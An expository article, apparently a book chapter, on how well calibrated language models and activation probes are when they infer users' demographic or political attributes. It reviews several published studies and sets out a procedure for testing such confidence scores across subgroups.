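The capital of Australia is Canberra regardless of who asks, so a model that knows this can answer with near certainty. Dana's messages about property taxes and a hunting licence may not contain enough information to determine her politics, however much the reader knows. Suppose 1,000 users write messages much like hers and 700 of them are conservative. (These figures are invented, as are any below without a named source.) Unless something else in the messages separates the 700 from the 300, the best estimate of the probability that any one of these users is conservative is 0.7. A model that gives 0.95 is overconfident by 25 percentage points, and knowing more about the world wouldn't justify the higher number.

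An overconfident model becomes better calibrated on trivia as it learns more facts. When it guesses about people, the information in the text limits how accurate it can be, so its confidence has to stay within the same limit for it to be well calibrated.

### Predicting income from a census record

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested models on questions of this kind. Their software, folktexts, turns a record from the American Community Survey into a short text that describes a US resident surveyed in 2018 and lists ten facts, such as age, occupation and marital status. The model is then asked whether the person's income was above $50,000. The main test covered 160,000 people, 37% of whom earned more than that. People with the same ten facts can have different incomes, so even a perfect model would often have to give a middling score.

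The researchers obtained scores in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, they took the model's token probabilities for "A" and "B", rescaled them to add up to 1, and averaged the results over both orders of the answers. In the other version, they asked the model for the probability that the person earned more than $50,000 and used the number in its reply. The table shows six of the instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests.

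| Model | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated probability | Discrimination, token probability | Discrimination, stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Yi 34B | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

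Stated probabilities had the lower ECE for nine of the ten instruction-tuned models, Yi being the exception. They were slightly worse at ranking people, probably because the models kept stating the same few numbers, which produced many ties. (The paper's text puts GPT-4o's ECE for stated probabilities at 0.05, lower than the 0.08 in its results table.)

Giving everyone a probability of 0.37 would produce a Brier score of 0.23. With token probabilities, only five of the ten models beat that, although all ten ranked people far better than chance. With stated probabilities, all but the two Gemma models at least matched it.

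Instruction tuning seems to have made the token probabilities overconfident. Models mostly gave scores near 0.5 before tuning, but often gave scores near 0 or 1 afterward. Llama 3 70B ranked people equally well before and after, with a discrimination of 0.86, but it went from underconfident by 0.07 to overconfident by 0.22.

Cruz and colleagues then varied how much information Mixtral 8x7B received about each person. Given only place of birth and race, which barely predict income, the untuned model gave nearly everyone a score close to the base rate, and its ECE was 0.01. Given the same facts, the tuned model had an average score of about 0.15 and an ECE of 0.22. With two more facts, the tuned model's average score of 0.38 was almost exactly right, but its ECE was still 0.21 because the scores were spread much too widely.

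Such distortions can look like bias against a subgroup. Suppose 25% of one subgroup and 60% of another earn more than $50,000. A model that moves every correct score halfway towards 0.5 gives the subgroups average scores of 0.375 and 0.55, which is too high for the poorer subgroup and too low for the richer one. A model that pushes scores towards 0 and 1 tends to do the opposite. Cruz and colleagues found this pattern for Black and White people: untuned models' scores favoured Black people, and tuned models' scores favoured White people. If these distortions were the whole explanation, applying the same correction to everyone's scores would fix the errors for both subgroups.

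The tuned Mixtral 8x22B scored Black people 0.17 lower on average than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income, so the two groups would need different corrections. Most of the other models showed much smaller differences.

Good calibration on one question also didn't carry over to others. GPT-4o mini's stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.05 for income, 0.10 for public health insurance, 0.15 for travel time to work, 0.22 for moving house and 0.23 for employment. On moving house, the tuned Gemma 2B had an ECE of 0.02 but a discrimination of 0.50, so it was well calibrated but no better than chance at telling who had moved. A developer who has tested a model's guesses about age has therefore learned little about its guesses about political party.

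The advantage of stated probabilities may not carry over either. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and they predicted outcomes from a list of facts about a known population, whereas a chatbot has only what the user typed. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that stated confidence was much worse than token probabilities on a difficult exam. The results may differ because in folktexts the model estimates how likely a fact about a person is, while in exam studies it grades its own answer. Neither study tested that explanation, but if it is correct, it may be better to ask "What is the probability that this user is conservative?" than to ask for a guess and then a confidence.

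### Guessing from what people write

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early test of whether language models can infer personal attributes from people's own writing. The researchers had nine models, including GPT-4, infer eight attributes, such as age, sex, income and location, from 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit profiles. The models reached up to 85% accuracy with their first guess, and up to 95% if any of three guesses counted. In one example, GPT-4 placed a commenter in Melbourne because they complained about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre used there.

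Staab and colleagues read the Reddit profiles and labelled them by hand, and these labels, rather than answers from the users, served as the correct answers. They rated from 1 to 5 how certain they were of each label and how hard it was to infer. They could see which forum each comment came from, which the models could not, and could search the web for the hardest cases. The ratings measure the human labellers' certainty, so they can't show whether a model's confidence is calibrated.

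The labels also cover only 1,184, or 28%, of the 4,160 possible guesses (eight attributes for each of 520 people). For the main test, the researchers then selected labels by their certainty rating. The comments came from forums that the researchers had chosen because people were likely to reveal personal details there.

A test built this way is good evidence that models can extract what a careful reader could find, but it leaves out the people the reader would have been unsure about, who are the ones a classifier should give middling scores. A model that always states 85% confidence would look perfectly calibrated on the labelled attributes if 85% of its guesses about them were right. If only half of its guesses about the unlabelled attributes were right, its accuracy over all 4,160 would be about 60%, and it would be overconfident by 25 points.

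### Questions that contain no clue

At the other extreme, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, gave 18 models 212 questions that were meant to reveal nothing about the person asking. The questions covered subjects such as finance, health and travel, for example "What should I know before going on a cruise?" The prompt asked for that person's gender, race, socioeconomic status, location and education, with two possible values for each. The researchers counted how often a model chose a value instead of answering "unknown" or something similar.

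GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 chose a value almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Larger models didn't consistently decline more often, and a model that rarely guessed one attribute could still guess another often. For example, Qwen2.5-72B seldom guessed race or gender but guessed education for more than 95% of the questions.

Most models guessed "male" much more often than "female", and nearly all guesses about race and location were "White" and "urban". Models also usually guessed high status and high education. In the researchers' example, the model inferred that the person asking the cruise question was wealthy because cruises are expensive, and a woman because of an assumed liking for planning ahead.

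Panda and colleagues treat declining to guess as the only correct response. That rule is sensible for labels, but a model with no clue about the user's group can still give a correct probability by stating the base rate. The study recorded labels but not probabilities, so a guess made with 55% confidence would count the same as one made with 99% confidence.

Some of the questions may not be quite neutral either. One asks how teachers can make online learning more engaging, which is at least weak evidence that the person asking teaches and therefore has a degree, so a score above the base rate for "high education" would be reasonable. Such questions might explain a little of the high rate of guesses about education, but surely not guesses on 95% of all the questions.

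The researchers also looked for signs that models tailor ordinary answers to an unstated guess about the user's gender. For three models, they compared the answer to each plain question with answers written for a man and for a woman. The plain answer was usually a little closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. For questions where GPT-4.1 Mini guessed "male", the average distance was 0.93 from the version for a man and 0.96 from the version for a woman. This is consistent with tailoring, but the topic of the question could have influenced both the guess and the plain answer.

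Adding an instruction to abstain when evidence is lacking removed most of the guesses without any retraining. The instruction prevents baseless labels, but it also shows that a model's refusal rate depends partly on the prompt, so developers can't treat the number of refusals as a direct measure of uncertainty.

### When a probe's score is a probability

Probes such as those in TalkTuner can't abstain, because they return a number between 0 and 1 for any message, including "thanks" or a request to convert miles to kilometres. That number can be treated as a probability only if it matches observed frequencies.

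Messages that contain no clue about the user's group are an especially good test of calibration. Suppose a developer trains a gender probe on conversations between a chatbot and invented characters, half of them men, and every conversation contains something stereotypical. The probe never has to learn how to score a message without such a clue. Its weighted sum of activations for that message could be positive or negative for reasons unrelated to gender, such as the message's length. If the probe gives these messages an average score of 0.9 for "male", and half of the people who send them are men, its average is 40 percentage points too high on what may be the most common kind of message.

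Clean training data makes extreme scores more likely. When a weighted sum can separate the training examples almost perfectly, the fitting procedure can keep reducing its error by making the weights larger, which pushes the scores towards 0 and 1. A weighted sum of 5,120 activations can easily separate artificial conversations this well. The usual remedy is to penalize large weights, but a penalty chosen for artificial conversations may not suit real ones.

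Before calling a probe's output a probability, a developer should normalize the outputs for all categories so that they add up to 1, then collect real conversations from users who have reported the attribute, fit a correction on some of the users and measure calibration on the rest. The conversations should match the lengths at which the system will use the score, since a probe trained on one-line introductions may behave differently after ten messages. Messages that reveal nothing about the attribute should get an average score equal to the share of their senders who belong to the group. If the average is wrong for these messages but right for longer ones, a correction that uses only the score won't be enough.

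### Refusal as a level of confidence

A language model that can answer "Unknown" has in effect two levels of confidence, one when it gives a label and one when it doesn't. The evaluator can treat these as a coarse rating scale. As with a 1-to-5 rating, the evaluator has to count how many users at each level belong to each group before assigning probabilities to that level.

In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) provide the data for such a count. They drew 19,998 people from North Carolina's voter file. The sample had 5,000 each who reported being White, Black or Hispanic, plus 2,998 Asian voters and 2,000 others. The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 7B each voter's full name and the country code "US", and asked for a racial category or "Unknown", but not for a confidence score. Their comparison tools included pyethnicity, a neural network trained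 on voter files. The table covers the 17,998 voters in the four main groups.

| Tool | Voters labelled | Labels that are right | All voters labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | 89.3% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.7% | 78.6% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6% | 73.5% | 70.3% |
| pyethnicity | 100% | 78.5% | 78.5% |

Haiku looks like the most accurate tool when only the voters it labelled are counted, mainly because of which voters it labelled. On those same voters, pyethnicity was right 90.0% of the time, slightly more often than Haiku. When Pipal and colleagues restricted pyethnicity to the half of voters for which its confidence was highest, it was right on 94.1%.

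Haiku tended to leave the harder cases unlabelled. Pyethnicity was right on only 66.6% of those voters. A test on 200 voters gave similar evidence. When the request mentioned academic research, Haiku labelled 82% of them instead of 50%, but its accuracy on the voters it labelled fell from 80% to 61%. If its original labels stayed the same, only about 31% of the additional ones were right, little better than picking one of four groups at random.

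Ambiguous names show more directly whether a model declines when it should. Pipal and colleagues asked for the gender of 10,000 Chinese given names written in the Latin alphabet, for which they had records of how many men and women have each name. For some names, 50% to 60% of bearers share one gender, so the right score is close to 0.5. Haiku gave a gender for 4.8% of these, compared with 11.5% of the names for which more than 80% of bearers share a gender. It declined more often when the name was uninformative, but it also declined for nearly nine out of ten names that were strong evidence. Asking for a probability could have distinguished these two kinds of name, which both received the answer "Unknown" when the model declined.

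A model may also decline for reasons unrelated to its uncertainty. About 21% of Haiku's answers about the voters' race were explicit refusals and 29% were "Unknown". In a smaller test, adding the voter's county reduced the share of voters that Haiku labelled from 53.8% to 31.1%, even though the county is useful evidence. Pipal and colleagues suggest that naming a place made the request look more like a question about an identifiable person. A prompt that asked for "ethnic or cultural background" produced labels for only 1% of voters.

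### Who goes unlabelled

Haiku labelled 81.8% of Hispanic voters and 70.6% of Asian voters, but only 32.5% of White voters and 25.0% of Black voters. It labelled 16.8% of all Black voters correctly. A chatbot that adapted its answers only when Haiku returned a label would adapt them for most Hispanic users but give three quarters of Black users the default answers.

A missing label is also evidence about a voter's race. White, Black and Hispanic voters each made up a quarter of the full sample, but the roughly 10,200 voters without a label were about 33% White, 37% Black and 9% Hispanic. Suppose a voter's surname and address give scores of 0.5 for White and 0.5 for Hispanic. Haiku left 67.5% of White voters and 18.2% of Hispanic voters unlabelled, so if it doesn't label this voter, the score for White rises to 0.675/(0.675 + 0.182), or about 0.79. If the scores were instead 0.5 for White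 and 0.5 for Black, a missing label would raise the score for Black only to 0.53.

This calculation falsely assumes that Haiku's answer is unrelated to surname and address among people of the same race, when Haiku also receives the surname. Pipal and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to combine BISG with each model's answers, treating refusals and "Unknown" as separate answers. Adding Haiku's answers raised the share of voters whose race was guessed correctly from 74.1% to 78.3%, but the log loss got worse because counting the surname twice made the scores overconfident.

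They then fitted a model on half of the voters to combine BISG's scores with the language model's answers, and tested it on the other half. This improved both measures. With Gemini's answers, accuracy was 81.4% and log loss was 0.79, compared with 77.4% and 0.87 for BISG's scores corrected the same way without a language model. The scores suit a sample with equal numbers of White, Black and Hispanic voters and would need adjusting for the real electorate.

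The balanced sample also overstates how often Haiku would answer in practice. In the full voter file, 69.2% of voters are White and 21.5% are Black, the two groups for which Haiku declined most often. Applying its refusal rate for each group to those shares suggests it would leave about 66% of the state's voters unlabelled, compared with half of the balanced sample.

Among Black voters, those Haiku declined to classify differed in age from the group as a whole. Voters for whom it answered "Unknown" were 55.0 years old on average, and those for whom it explicitly refused were 47.5, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters in the sample. Pipal and colleagues point out that distinctive first names may be more common among younger people, which would make older Black voters harder to identify, but their data can't confirm this.

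This selection distorted the estimated age gap. White voters in the sample were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, but Haiku's labels put the gap at 10.3 years. To separate the causes, the researchers recomputed the gap using the true race of the voters Haiku had labelled. Missing labels inflated the gap by 4.4 years, and wrong labels added the other 1.6. Weighting the labelled voters by race can't remove the error from missing labels, because the labelled Black voters are younger than Black voters in general.

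For party registration, wrong labels mattered more than missing ones. In the sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. Labels from every tool in the comparison understated this gap, by 36% to 65%. Haiku's labels gave the closest estimate, about 34 points, and Qwen's gave the furthest, about 18.

Weighting voters by their scores did not improve the estimates, which were 58% to 81% too small. The same effect shrank a 40-point gap to less than 7 points in the earlier example with calibrated scores. BIRDiE, applied to BISG scores based on surname and county, gave a gap of 54.1 points, close to the truth. When the scores were less informative, its estimates depended more on how the researchers handled differences between counties.

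Using pyethnicity's label wherever Haiku gave none almost eliminated the error in the age gap, but it made the party gap 26 points too small, compared with 19 for Haiku alone. An estimate can also get worse when the scores for individuals get better. Correcting BISG's scores on half the sample improved their accuracy and log loss, but BIRDiE's error on the party gap grew from 2 points to 10. A developer therefore has to test the quantity she intends to report as well as the scores.

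All these results come from names in one state and from two outcomes. A conversation contains different clues, so a chatbot could decline to guess for different groups. The method still applies to chatbots, because the evaluator only needs to record who got no answer and know which group they belong to.

### Testing stated confidence about users

A developer should start with a random sample of users and ask them for their group and for the attributes that define the subgroups of interest. She may need to recruit extra members of rare subgroups. She then runs the model on the users' actual conversations, with the same prompt and settings as in the product, and asks it for a probability for each group. She records "Unknown" answers, refusals and unreadable numbers as separate results.

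Suppose she tests guesses about party on 1,250 users who write in English and 1,250 who write in Spanish.

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Users who got a score | 1,000 | 500 |
| Their average score for "Democrat" | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Share of them who are Democrats | 60% | 60% |
| Users who got no score | 250 | 750 |
| Share of them who are Democrats | 50% | 40% |

The scores for English speakers are 2 points too high on average, which could be chance. For Spanish speakers they are 15 points too high, about seven times the standard error. Pooling the 1,500 users with scores would give a difference of about 6 points and hide most of the error for Spanish speakers.

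The missing scores create a second error. Spanish speakers without a score are less likely to be Democrats than those with one, so the share among all Spanish speakers is only 48%. An analyst who averaged the available scores would report 75%, which is 27 points too high. Miscalibrated scores account for 15 of those points, and leaving out the users without scores accounts for the other 12.

The developer should also compare scores with observed frequencies in a few equal-mass bins within each subgroup, and separately check conversations with no apparent clue to the user's group. If the Brier score is no better than a flat forecast's for the same subgroup, the system would do better to use the base rate or ask the user.

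She can then fit a correction on half of the users in each subgroup and test it on the other half. She can assign users without a score the share observed among similar users in the first half, about 0.5 for the English speakers and 0.4 for the Spanish speakers. Explicit refusals and "Unknown" answers may well have different shares, in which case she should assign each its own.
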